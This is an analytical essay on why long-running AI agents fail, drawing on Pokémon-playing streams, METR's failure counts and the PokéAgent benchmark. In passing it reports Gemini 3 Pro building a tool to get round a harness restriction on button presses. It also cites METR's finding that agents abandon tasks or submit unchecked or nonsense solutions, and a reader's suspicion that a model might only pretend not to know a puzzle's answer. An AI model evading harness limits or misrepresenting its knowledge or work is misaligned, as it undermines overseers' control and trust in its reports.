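# Which failures of long-running AI agents shrink as models improve, and which persist

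## How a long-running agent works and five ways it can fail

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. A long-running agent is a language model that works on one task in a loop for hundreds to hundreds of thousands of steps. The task might be to move a large codebase to a new framework, run a simulated shop or play a video game from start to finish. These agents can misread what is on the screen, get lost, act on false beliefs, drop workable plans and lose sight of their goals. Distinguishing these failures matters because a fix for one often does nothing for another.

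### The loop

One round of the loop is a step, which some sources call an action, a turn or a reasoning step. Software around the model, known as the harness, sends the model a picture or a text description of the current situation. The model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, such as pressing a button or running a command. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the input for the next step. Lance Martin's *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the harness as everything that turns a bare model into a working agent: the loop, the tools, the handling of past material and the guardrails.

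The model carries nothing over from one step to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and they stay fixed during an ordinary run. Each call to the model is also independent of the one before. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) explains that the input must therefore contain whatever the next decision requires from the past. For Anthropic's model Claude, Martin writes, the harness has to send the instructions, tool descriptions and past actions again at every turn. The agent is a long series of separate calls, even though it looks to a viewer like one continuous player.

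That file cannot grow without limit. The context window is the amount of text and images that a model can take into account at one step, and a run of tens of thousands of steps produces far more than fits. Anthropic reports in its guidance on harnesses for long-running applications that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the window fills. The usual remedy is summarisation, also called compaction. The model writes a shorter account of the older material, the harness discards the original, and the run continues on the shortened history. Some harnesses instead clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a handoff document, which must contain enough for that agent to continue the work.

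Agents can also keep notes, text that they write to files or a scratchpad and read back after the original context is gone. A hobbyist's blog post, *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), documents an easy-to-follow harness of about 800 lines. At each turn the model receives one screenshot and its own notes. It has two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for overwriting the notes. Every 20 turns the harness asks the model for a progress summary and replaces the whole history, including the screenshots, with that summary. If the agent passes a locked gate on turn 12 and mentions it in neither the summary nor the notes, it has no record of the gate on turn 21.

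So a lot depends on what the agent writes down. Martin reports that an early Claude model had 31 files after 14,000 steps of a game, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, while a later model had ten files, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

Most harnesses have more parts than the hobbyist's. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into four parts: a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads at every step), sub-agents (further model calls that specialise in, say, battles or puzzles), skills (reusable routines, such as a program that finds paths) and memory. The same arrangement works for agents outside games. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), William Hu describes agents that spend most of their time asleep. When an event such as a scheduled task wakes an agent, it does its work, saves information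 about what happened and goes back to sleep. The saved information provides continuity between these sessions, so a customer may have the impression that the assistant has been working continuously for months.

### The Pokémon runs

Much of the public evidence about long runs comes from livestreams of models playing Pokémon, a series of role-playing games that began on Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996. The player guides a character through towns, caves and fields seen from above, talks to the inhabitants, and catches and trains creatures for turn-based battles. The battles are easier for a language model than the errands the games require before the player can progress. A tree or a guard may block the road until the player has found an item or spoken to someone elsewhere, so getting past an obstacle in one town may require a fact learned in another town thousands of steps earlier. The player has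 only eight buttons and, in the oldest games, a screen of 160 by 144 pixels.

Julian Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, puts an average human playthrough of Pokémon Red at 26 hours. Readers objected that the figure probably describes people who already play games. Either way, the early agents were far slower. When Bradshaw was writing, Claude had been in one cave, Mt. Moon, for 24 hours straight.

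David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs the Claude stream, which began in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted a place to see how Claude copes with working over a very long period. The stream inspired Joel Zhang, a software engineer then unaffiliated with Google, to build a similar one for Google's Gemini models. Zhang and researchers from Princeton and Google DeepMind later described the Gemini runs in *Continual Harness*. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 and two more games by November.

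In those early runs, both models had more to work with than screenshots. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) reports that both harnesses laid extra information over the screenshots and supplied facts from the game's working memory, such as the player's location. They also let the model save text, helped it find paths and summarised its context from time to time. A second copy of the model acted as a critic to help the first when it got stuck in common ways. The details differed a good deal. Claude could name a spot on the visible screen and have a tool walk the character there. Gemini got fuller text labels and a text map of its surroundings, and handed difficult routes to another copy of Gemini that worked them out by reasoning. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini harness also summarised the history every 100 turns and kept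 three goals in order of priority.

Each of these aids compensates for something the models did badly. In their own experiments, Karten and colleagues supply a text map with dots for walkable ground and hash marks for walls because, they say, models that read images are known to struggle with fine spatial detail. Martin notes that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that those assumptions become outdated. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or game data.

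### Five kinds of failure

Suppose an agent playing a game of this sort has to collect a parcel from a shopkeeper. It reaches the shop, spends forty steps outside without going in, and then walks away. This example is invented, but it will be familiar to anyone who has watched the streams. At least five different faults could have caused this behavior.

The agent may have missed the door because of visual misperception, which means failing to see or misidentifying something in the image given to the model. In this case, the door is in the screenshot, but the model mistakes it for part of the wall and so never tries to go through. The label doesn't apply if the door is outside the screenshot.

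In a navigation failure, the model sees the relevant objects correctly but fails to find or follow a route, or to track positions and layouts. Suppose the agent sees the door of a shop behind a fence, which has a gap a little way to the east. The agent may walk into the fence, or it may go through the gap, miscount, and end up pressing "up" against the wall one tile to the left of the door.

A third agent stands in front of the door and does not try it, because it states in its reasoning that the shopkeeper has locked up for the night, although the game has no opening hours. This is a hallucinated belief, a false statement about the state or rules of the environment that the agent treats as fact and acts on. "Belief" here means a statement in the agent's reasoning or notes on which later actions depend, and implies nothing about an inner life.

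Plan abandonment is dropping a workable plan, or stopping the task, before it is finished and without good reason. For example, the agent works out the way round the fence, follows half of it, bumps into a passer-by and goes off to train its creatures instead. Whoever reads the log has to judge whether the agent had a good reason. An agent that turns back because its team is one battle from defeat has changed its plan sensibly.

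Finally, the agent may have forgotten why it wanted to enter the shop. Goal loss occurs when an agent stops pursuing its assigned goal, or stops obeying a standing instruction, because it forgot the goal or instruction, let something else displace it or wrongly marked it as done. Suppose the harness summarises the history while the agent is outside the shop, and the summary records the agent's position and its team's health but omits the parcel. At the next step, nothing in the context gives the agent a reason to enter a shop, so walking on is a reasonable choice. In plan abandonment, by contrast, the parcel would still be in the agent's list of goals as it walked away.

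### Telling them apart in a log

A full log of a run contains the images, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results, and every summary and note. This is usually enough to narrow down the fault. Changing one thing and rerunning the agent from the same point provides a second kind of evidence.

| Kind of failure | What the log would contain | A change that should get the agent inside |
|---|---|---|
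| Visual misperception | The door is in the screenshot; the model's description of the scene omits it or calls it something else | A text label on the door |
| Navigation failure | The reasoning places the door correctly; the moves run into the fence or stop at the wrong tile | A tool that walks the character to a chosen spot |
| Hallucinated belief | A statement that the door is locked, with no earlier screen or dialogue behind it and no attempt to open it | An instruction to test the door |
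| Plan abandonment | A correct route, the parcel still listed as a goal, and a switch to something else with no new obstacle | An instruction to finish the route first |
| Goal loss | The parcel appears in the early context and is missing, or ticked off, in a later summary or note | A restatement of the task |

The experiments in the right-hand column are worth running because a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what it saw. The interface may not supply all of that reasoning. The hobbyist who replicated the vision-only run received only summaries. In those logs, shortly after Claude Fable 5 picked its first creature, its reasoning described the rival as about to choose Charmander and start a fight, before either had happened on screen. The model knew the game from its training data. An agent that walks straight to a door may likewise be relying on a walkthrough it saw in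 training, so a correct move does not prove that it read the screen correctly. Emulators can save and reload an exact position, so researchers can run the same moment twice, with and without the label on the door.

One failure often causes the next, which makes the original failure harder to identify. The agent at the shop might miss the door, conclude that the shop is shut, write "shop closed" in its notes, leave town because of that note, and then omit the parcel from its next summary. Someone who read only the end of the log would record goal loss, but a reminder about the parcel would send the agent back to a door it still could not see.

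Real runs contain such chains. In an early test of the hobbyist's harness, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then relied on the note instead of the live screen for its remaining 1,800 or so turns. In one of the runs that Bradshaw followed, Claude lost a battle and reappeared at a healing centre on the near side of Mt. Moon. It wrongly concluded that it had already crossed the cave and deleted its notes on the route. The false belief led to goal loss, because the agent treated an unfinished goal as done, and deleting the notes made its next attempt at navigation harder.

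Some failures fit none of the five descriptions. Karten and colleagues report that their Gemini agents also made tool calls with missing parameters. One agent wrote itself a tool for choosing a flight destination, called it in a format the harness did not accept, and stayed stuck for 1,003 turns. Whatever the cause, any of the five failures can pass in a few steps or repeat for days because the agent does not notice that it is repeating itself.

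Which of these kinds of failure become rarer as models improve, and why do the others persist? A kind that persists may be an architectural limit, meaning that it follows from fixed weights, a limited context window and written notes, and would remain if the same design were given a more capable model. Or it may come from something that better training or better tools can change. The missed door seems to be a problem with the agent's vision, which training can improve. The lost parcel is harder to classify, because the design forces the agent to summarise but doesn't force it to leave out the parcel.

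## How to tell whether a kind of failure is shrinking

One kind of failure can come to dominate an agent's logs, even if the agent commits it no more often than before, because other kinds have become rarer. To tell which kinds become less common as models improve, we need to know how often the agent failed in each way and how often it had the chance to.

### Share and rate

The failure share is the fraction of all observed failures that are of one kind. The failure rate per opportunity is the number of failures of one kind divided by the number of occasions on which that failure could have happened. With F for the number of failures, N for the number of opportunities and k for the kind:

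share(k) = F(k) ÷ total of F over all kinds

rate(k) = F(k) ÷ N(k)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an older and a newer agent play the same stretch of a game. Each looks at 1,000 objects that matter to its task and starts 100 workable plans.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objects misread, out of 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Plans dropped, out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All failures | 100 | 20 |
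| Dropped plans as a share of failures | 10% | 50% |
| Dropped plans per plan started | 10% | 10% |

The newer agent is exactly as likely to drop a plan as the older one. Plan abandonment makes up five times as large a share of the newer agent's failures because that agent makes fewer visual errors. The share is still useful to a developer deciding what to fix next, but it doesn't show whether a problem has grown.

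Raw counts can also mislead, because they rise when an agent runs for longer. If better vision lets the newer agent play three times as long, it will start 300 plans instead of 100 and drop 30 instead of 10, even though the rate is still 10%. Since F(k) equals rate(k) × N(k), a failure's share of the total can rise because the agent got worse at avoiding it, met more occasions for it, or got better at everything else.

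Opportunities for failure are easy to count for some kinds of failure and nearly impossible to count for others. You can count the relevant objects on screen for visual misperception, and the summaries for goal loss, since each summary could omit the goal. But a model with a larger context window needs fewer summaries, so it could lose its goal less often per hour of play without writing better summaries. Opportunities for hallucinated beliefs are the hardest to count, because an agent's reasoning contains thousands of statements about the game and nobody has a list of them.

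A program can measure navigation failures. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues compared the routes that the agent's own pathfinding programs produced between fixed entry and exit points on the game's maps with the shortest possible routes, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds exactly. The programs' routes were almost 50% longer than the shortest at the start of a run, but the excess soon fell below 10%. Every route counts as an opportunity for failure, and no one has to judge what counts as a failure.

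Even a small error rate per step can make most long runs fail. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. Agents recover from many errors, so this calculation overstates the problem, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, did find that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. If developers give better models longer tasks, many runs can still fail even as the error rate per step falls.

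### What METR's failure counts can support

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared why an older and a newer model failed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sampled 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and 32 by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from about a year later. They read the logs and assigned each run exactly one cause of failure.

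| Label | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Premature abandonment of the task | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |

Repeating failed actions includes rerunning a command that keeps producing an error instead of trying something else. Premature abandonment covers agents that stop midway and submit nonsense, as well as agents that submit a solution without checking it. This category is broader than plan abandonment because it includes an agent that carries out its whole plan but skips the final check.

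The percentages are shares of a sample that contained only failed runs, so the table doesn't show how often either model failed. Kwa and colleagues point out that o1 succeeds at more tasks, so its failures are on harder tasks.

The fraction of all runs that end in a given failure equals the fraction of runs that fail multiplied by that failure's share of failed runs. The share for repeated actions fell about sixfold from GPT-4 to o1, and o1 also failed less often overall, so the fraction of all runs that ended this way must have fallen even further. The share for abandonment roughly doubled, so abandonment ended a larger fraction of o1's runs only if o1 failed more than about half as often as GPT-4.

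Much of the rise in abandonment's share of failures would be expected from the fall in repetition alone. Excluding runs that ended in repeated actions, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's remaining 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's remaining 30 (53%). If o1 had repeated itself less but otherwise failed in the same proportions as GPT-4, abandonment's share of all failures would have risen from 26% to about 39%, which is more than half of the observed increase. An agent caught in a loop also never reaches the point where it could submit too early.

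The samples are also small. If the underlying shares were equal, a difference as large as the one in repeated actions would occur about 0.2% of the time by an exact test, and one as large as the difference in abandonment about 7% of the time. The difference in repeated actions is therefore hard to explain by chance, though the one in abandonment could be due to chance.

Some of the drop from 12 to 2 may be due to the harness, because GPT-4 and o1 ran in different ones. GPT-4's harness asks the model for a single command and executes it. METR's staff thought that o1 struggled to act as an agent, so they gave it a harness called Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and score all six. It then executes the command with the highest average score. An agent that has to produce and grade six candidates seems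 much less likely to keep repeating a broken command, whichever model it uses. Kwa and colleagues treat the drop as support for their impression that newer models adapt better to mistakes. They saw better recovery from GPT-4o onwards, and GPT-4o ran in the simple harness, so the improvement is probably real, but nobody can work out its size from these counts.

Even a perfect count of runs would not show how often an agent repeats a failed action when it has the chance. That chance arises only after an action fails, so if o1 makes fewer errors, it has fewer chances to repeat one. The table would look the same whether o1 had learned to change course or needed to do so less often.

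### Claude's record in Pokémon Red

On the Claude stream, successive models have played the same game. The player earns eight badges by beating the leaders of eight gyms, then crosses a last cave, Victory Road, to reach the final battles.

| Model | Furthest point | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | About 35,000 in one run; more than 200,000 in another, also for three badges |
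| Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road | About 230,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there, then months inside |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished the game in May 2026 | Not comparable, because one step could hold more button presses |

There is obviously progress here, but the harness changed too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a navigation tool, text from the game's memory and a second copy of the model as critic. According to the stream's own list of changes for Opus 4.5, quoted by Joshua Levine, the navigation tool could now cross water and use the side entrances of gates. It also stopped planning routes over tiles that spin or teleport the player, and the harness now waited for a spinning player to come to rest before taking the next screenshot. These changes removed opportunities for failure, such as following the tool's route onto a spin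 tile, without any change in the model.

For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots as a visual reference, and let the model press the A button several times in one step during dialogue. Other changes in recent versions removed the critic, hints about the visuals, general advice in the prompt, and the limits meant to prevent mistakes with memory files and button presses. Nobody has run the older models in the newest harness, so the net effect of these changes can't be calculated.

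Step counts are a poor measure of skill. One viewer who followed the runs thought Opus 4.7 would look slower than Opus 4.6 if measured by button presses, but granted that earlier models might have made more mistakes with longer sequences. The problem remains even in a fixed harness. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 never went above three in informal runs with the same tool. *Continual Harness* avoids this by counting presses, so a single call for A, A and down counts as three.

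The totals also depend heavily on a few places where a model takes a very long time. Opus 4.5 spent about 70% of its 230,000 steps in two buildings, just over 50,000 in an office building and 112,000 in a mansion. An otherwise identical model that got through both quickly would have seemed more than three times as fast.

An agent that gets stuck early never reaches later obstacles, so a count of its failures leaves out any it would have made there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never failed at the boulder puzzles of Victory Road because it never got that far. Opus 4.5 did, and viewers learned that it apparently couldn't see the switches onto which the player must push the boulders. Counting this failure in the two models' logs would give zero for the weaker model and a great many for the stronger one. Starting both models from the same saved position inside the cave would give them the same opportunities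 to fail. Karten and colleagues do something similar in their training experiments, where some runs begin from saved positions in the middle of the game.

Charts of progress also need a fixed order of milestones, which the game doesn't impose. Opus 4.7 often left one dungeon half done and went to another, so a smooth line through its milestones hides a lot of travelling. Luck also affects progress. Earlier Claudes tended to escape from caves with a move called Dig, which reset the puzzles. Opus 4.7 happened to have no creature that could learn Dig, and it later threw away the item that teaches it. One viewer thought this was lucky and another thought Dig would only have wasted time, but one run isn't enough to tell who was right.

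### Tools and remembered walkthroughs

Comparisons between companies' models are weaker still. On his stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks people not to treat the stream as a benchmark, since Gemini and Claude have different tools and receive different information. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red from Hershey's basic code, also stresses how much the results depend on the tools. Zhang was still changing the harness during Gemini 2.5 Pro's first completed run of Pokémon Blue, which took about 106,500 actions. The second took 36,801, but between the two Google had updated the model and Zhang had developed the harness further.

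Labels such as "vision-only" don't reliably describe what a model receives. The hobbyist who replicated the FireRed run first examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses. Some that were advertised as playing from the screen alone also gave the model coordinates from the game's memory, and in one the screenshot never reached the model. Only one harness supplied nothing but screenshots, and it had no memory mechanism and stopped after 100 turns.

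One also can't simply subtract the effect of a harness, because that effect depends on the model. Karten and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemini 3 on Pokémon Emerald with a harness that rewrites its own instructions, tools and notes during play. The largest, Pro, reached 98% of the milestones with a minimal harness and 100% with the self-rewriting one, at about 40% lower cost. The smallest, Flash-Lite, fell from 20% to 13% or less.

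Remembered walkthroughs also confound the comparison, because Pokémon is among the most thoroughly described games on the internet. One town had held up an earlier Claude. The first Gemini run got past it largely because Gemini could recall that the way out was behind a tree on the east side, which the player has to cut down. Later Claudes could recall this too. In a log, this looks like better navigation, but the model may be no better at finding its way through a place that its training data doesn't describe.

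### Two Geminis in one harness

Zhang removed the biggest of these differences by having Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Crystal at the same time with the same harness. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes the race, which he streamed. *Continual Harness*, which he co-authored, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in roughly half the turns and with about 60% fewer tokens, the word fragments used to measure a model's input and output. The gap was widest at a lighthouse, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions. It spent 16,403 turns before obtaining the Fog Badge.

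That badge is usually the fourth in the game, which fits the total of four that Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent in 17 days, using 1.88 billion tokens. The article also gives 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an eightfold difference in performance, but these are projections for a game that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not finish. The twofold difference in turns is more reliable because it comes from milestones that both models reached.

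Days are a bad measure in any case, because they include downtime. In the Hacker News thread *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, opened by the user alphabetting, readers quoted Zhang's remark in his post that Gemini 3 Pro was often overloaded and lost long stretches to downtime. They also quoted his attempt to deal with remembered walkthroughs, in which the harness told both models to rely on what they observed and ignore what they knew of the game. Zhang then asked Gemini 3 Pro about one puzzle in a separate chat, and it usually gave the right solution, although it had failed to apply that solution during play. He took this as a sign that the instruction had worked. A sceptical reader replied that the model might only be acting as if it didn't know. Another suggested changing the puzzle's solution in the game as a cleaner test.

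A shared harness also doesn't stay the same for long when the models can write their own tools. Gemini 3 Pro got round a restriction in the harness by building a tool that sent a whole sequence of button presses at once, so a turn did not have a fixed size in this race either. The race makes it likely that Gemini 3 Pro is the better player, but it is much weaker evidence about kinds of failure. With only one run per model, a single loop at one lighthouse can account for most of the difference.

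### What the PokéAgent Challenge standardises

Two runs of the same model can differ in length by more than a factor of three, even with nothing changed between them. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, a benchmark for comparing game-playing agents, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models in one harness on the opening of Pokémon Emerald. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every time, but its fastest run took 6 hours 25 minutes and its slowest took 20 hours 45 minutes. That gap is larger than the factor of two that decided the Gemini race.

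The long-run part of the benchmark gives every agent the same game, route and scoring. The route has 15 milestones and ends with the first gym leader. Agents receive the screen image and some facts about their team, such as levels and health, but have to work out puzzles, obstacles and items from the image. They are ranked by the fraction of milestones reached, then by time, with ties broken by number of actions. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning adds to the time. In the accompanying competition, held from July to December 2025, the entry with the fewest steps (649) came fifth by time. The winner took 1,608 steps and 40 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human.

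The benchmark lets entrants use different harnesses and describes each system along five dimensions: how the game's state reaches the model, the tools, the memory, the feedback and any extra training. This lets the organisers hold the model fixed and change the rest. When they put leading models into programming harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, the agents frequently made wrong assumptions about how far they had got in the game. Models of the same class completed the route in the PokéAgent harness, so at least some false beliefs about progress depend on the harness.

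Karten, Grigsby and colleagues found that models with no harness completed effectively 0% of the route. That result was outdated within a few months, when Claude Fable 5 completed FireRed from screenshots. The short route is a more lasting limitation, because an agent that only has to reach the first gym has few chances to forget a goal it set 50,000 steps earlier. Even a perfect score would not measure how often agents forget goals in long runs.

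### How far to trust the labels

To count failures by kind, a person or a model has to read a log and name the cause of each failure, and people who watch the same run can disagree about the cause. Many viewers of the Victory Road runs believed that Opus 4.6 could not see the switches. One viewer objected that it often noticed an odd-looking tile, guessed that it was an item or floor decoration, and moved on. Depending on which account is right, months of play count as a failure of visual perception or mostly as a failure of reasoning.

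It helps if the labeller knows the material. Kwa and colleagues had several people score solutions to programming problems from one of METR's own code repositories. Scores from different maintainers of the code correlated at 88–91%, while scores from outside contractors correlated at 50–60%. Finding the cause of a failed run may be harder than grading code, because the first mistake may come thousands of steps before the run visibly fails.

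Models can read far more logs than people can. *Continual Harness* relies on this by having the model that plays the game also diagnose its own failures. At regular intervals, the model reads the recent log, looks for signs such as navigation loops and stalled objectives, and edits its harness in response. Flash-Lite did worse with this arrangement than without it, which suggests that weak models diagnose failures poorly, though it may instead have made bad edits after a correct diagnosis, or made good edits and failed to use them. Milestones alone don't show which of these happened, so they can't replace checking a model's labels against those of people who know the game.

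When a judge makes labelling errors at the same rates for both models, the measured change in a failure's share is smaller than the real change. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of true cases of plan abandonment and wrongly applies that label to 10% of other failures. If plan abandonment makes up 10% of one model's failures and 50% of the other's, the measured shares will be 17% and 45%. The measured difference is in the right direction, but it is 28 percentage points instead of 40.

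Even the direction of a change becomes doubtful when the judge is better at reading one model's logs than the other's. This could easily happen because some providers supply only summaries of a model's reasoning, and a newer model may give a more plausible explanation for giving up. Researchers can guard against part of this by mixing the two models' logs, hiding which model produced each log, and having two people label each log independently.

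## Misreading what is on the screen

Visual misperception is the easiest failure to check, because anyone can compare what the model reports with the screenshot. In early 2025, leading models routinely failed to find the staircase in the first room of Pokémon Red. By June 2026, a model had finished a Pokémon game from screenshots alone. Better visual perception accounts for much of that change, though some of the best-known apparent failures of perception during that period had other causes.

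### How an image reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, so a component called the vision encoder first has to turn an image into tokens. It divides the image into small square patches and converts them into lists of numbers, which the rest of the model processes together with the text tokens. The encoder can be a tiny part of the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to its model card, only 401 million of them, about one in 7,000, are in the vision encoder.

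The rest of the model has to learn what image tokens mean. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes an earlier model in the series, reports training on about 15 trillion mixed image and text tokens. It argues for mixing them on the grounds that adding vision later leaves a model weaker in either language or vision.

An object on a game screen gets very few tokens. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a hobbyist doubled the width and height of each FireRed screenshot, and each enlarged screenshot took up a couple of hundred image tokens. The game's original screen is 240 by 160 pixels and shows a grid of 150 squares, each 16 pixels wide. That leaves little more than one token per square, and a switch fills only one square.

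An original Game Boy screen has 23,040 pixels, and recent models accept images of more than a million, so limits on image size were not the problem. Enlarging a screenshot by copying its pixels adds no information, but it spreads each object over more tokens, about four times as many when the width and height are doubled.

Fine detail disappears when there are too few tokens per object. A model may detect an arrow on the floor but be unable to tell which way it points.

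Models can misidentify small sprites, the drawings that stand for people and objects. With only 16 by 16 pixels, an artist can do little more than suggest a staircase with a few stripes, which the player recognizes from context. A model could detect every pixel and still mistake the stairs for a rug. Labeling the stairs should prevent that error, but enlarging the image may not.

A viewer of the Claude stream proposed that Claude misses things on the screen because of selective attention. In a language model, attention determines how strongly each token influences the next word. The tokens for a tree may be good enough to identify it but have almost no influence on the reasoning while the agent looks for something else. The agent would then miss the tree on one visit and name it on another, depending on its goal. The viewer inferred this from Claude's behavior, without measurements from inside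 the model.

The model also sees only still pictures. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes the Claude of the 2025 stream as essentially blind between frames and unable to hear the character bump into a tree. Claude had to infer from two nearly identical screenshots that it had mistaken a wall for a path, whereas a child playing the game would hear a thud and see the character stop.

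Even the arrangement of the input can matter. *Research Notes*, written anonymously, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro registered the screenshot consistently only if all the text came before it. OpenAI's o3 often overlooked material that arrived as the result of a tool call, so the author moved the screenshot into a separate message. Without these adjustments, errors caused partly by the harness would have looked in a log like poor vision in the model.

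### The staircase

Pokémon Red begins in a bedroom with a staircase in the back right corner. In *Research Notes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and usually o3 headed straight for the bed or a potted plant and confidently stated that the stairs were there. They then typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions, sometimes more, until they walked onto the real stairs more or less by accident.

The models misread the screen even though the harness coloured every blocked square red, every walkable square cyan and every person maroon. They tried to walk through red squares, and they identified stretches of open ground as buildings and searched them for doors. The colours showed where a model could walk but didn't identify objects, so they did little to stop it mistaking one thing for another.

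Only o3 went directly to the staircase, on one of several tries. In the same run it had trouble leaving the house, then spent a long time failing to pick up its first creature. Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than Claude at noticing exits and healing centres. When the author had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a text map while its character stood in tall grass in a forest, it drew an almost solid block of trees.

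This is plainly bad eyesight. The stairs were the very thing the models were looking for, so inattention doesn't explain why they missed them.

### The tree outside Erika's gym

*Research Notes* also attributes the end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress on the stream to vision. To continue, Claude had to cut down a particular small tree, but it couldn't tell that tree from the ordinary ones around it. It had already cut down a tree that stood by itself.

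The next four Claude models on the stream got no further in the story, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in late 2025. It found doors easily, recognised gyms, shops and healing centres as soon as they appeared, and picked out important characters. One reader suspected that Anthropic had simply trained it on more pictures of Pokémon. That may have helped, but earlier models already knew from text what the game contained and still couldn't find it on the screen.

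Opus 4.5 then reached the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, where a small tree blocks the way in. It walked around the top of the gym for about four days, or 8,000 steps, without noticing the tree. It correctly reasoned that it needed the move Cut, but tried to cut through the roof. Eventually it left to do something else. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

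The model and the picture of the tree were the same on both visits, so the vision encoder was evidently good enough. The context had changed, including what Claude was looking for. Viewers saw the same thing over a shorter period when Claude walked past the tree while searching for an open path, gave up, and spotted the tree minutes later on the way back. They compared this to the experiment in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

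One spot in a dungeon called the Team Rocket Hideout gives a rough estimate of how often Claude missed something it could have seen. The only way forward was over two arrow tiles immediately to its left, but its goal was to the right. Claude stood there dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. Even if "dozens" means only 24, it missed them on more than 80% of its visits. It lost about 9,000 steps to this mistake.

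Claude also made the opposite mistake in the hideout, reporting things that weren't there. After hours of searching for an elevator, it described a grey wall as the elevator, although it had correctly identified the real one earlier. Near its goal, it repeatedly mistook green boxes for arrow tiles, though it could usually tell them apart elsewhere. Weak vision is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have caused these errors about as often far from the goal as close to it.

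### The switches in Victory Road

In Victory Road, boulder switches delayed both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each switch is a round mark on a single floor tile. Opus 4.6 solved one of the puzzles by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach.

Opus 4.7 saw these switches without the zoom tool, although viewers assumed that Hershey had added the tool for Opus 4.7 because of them. Zooming did help in the Team Rocket Hideout, where it let Opus 4.7 tell which way the arrows pointed. That would fit with the difficulty being a shortage of tokens.

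There was further evidence for the viewer's theory that Opus 4.6 noticed the tile and dismissed it, although the more obvious explanation is that Opus 4.7 read the screen better. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the tile might be a switch and pushed a boulder there on purpose. It also sometimes thought of finding the right tile before moving anything, but then got distracted by a ladder or some other feature. When a boulder needs a destination and only one walkable tile looks unusual, it makes sense to try that tile first.

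A note that Opus 4.6 wrote about what a switch looks like strongly supports this objection. The viewer recalls that the note helped with the puzzles that followed, until Claude deleted it while tidying its files. A written description can't help an agent find something that its vision encoder doesn't register, so the switch was visible to the model in those puzzles, at least. The model lacked a memory of how things look in this game. A child who has played for twenty hours knows what an item on the ground looks like and can tell immediately when something isn't one.

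The recollection concerns only some of the puzzles, and Opus 4.6 may have seen the tile clearly one time and poorly another. Opus 4.7's success doesn't show whether vision was the problem either, because Opus 4.7 was better at both vision and reasoning. Giving Opus 4.6 a few saved screenshots and asking it to describe every floor tile would be more informative than months of play.

Hershey's other new tool, which stores screenshots, addresses this lack of visual memory. In one town, Opus 4.7 could read the "Poké" sign on a building it passed, but it said the building was the shop because the roof was blue. Later games in the series use blue roofs for shops and red roofs for healing centres, and every model on the stream made this mistake at first. When Opus 4.7 reached a second building, labelled "Mart", it checked its stored screenshot and worked out that the first building was probably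 the healing centre. Viewers thought the tool was useful in such cases but not decisive for the run.

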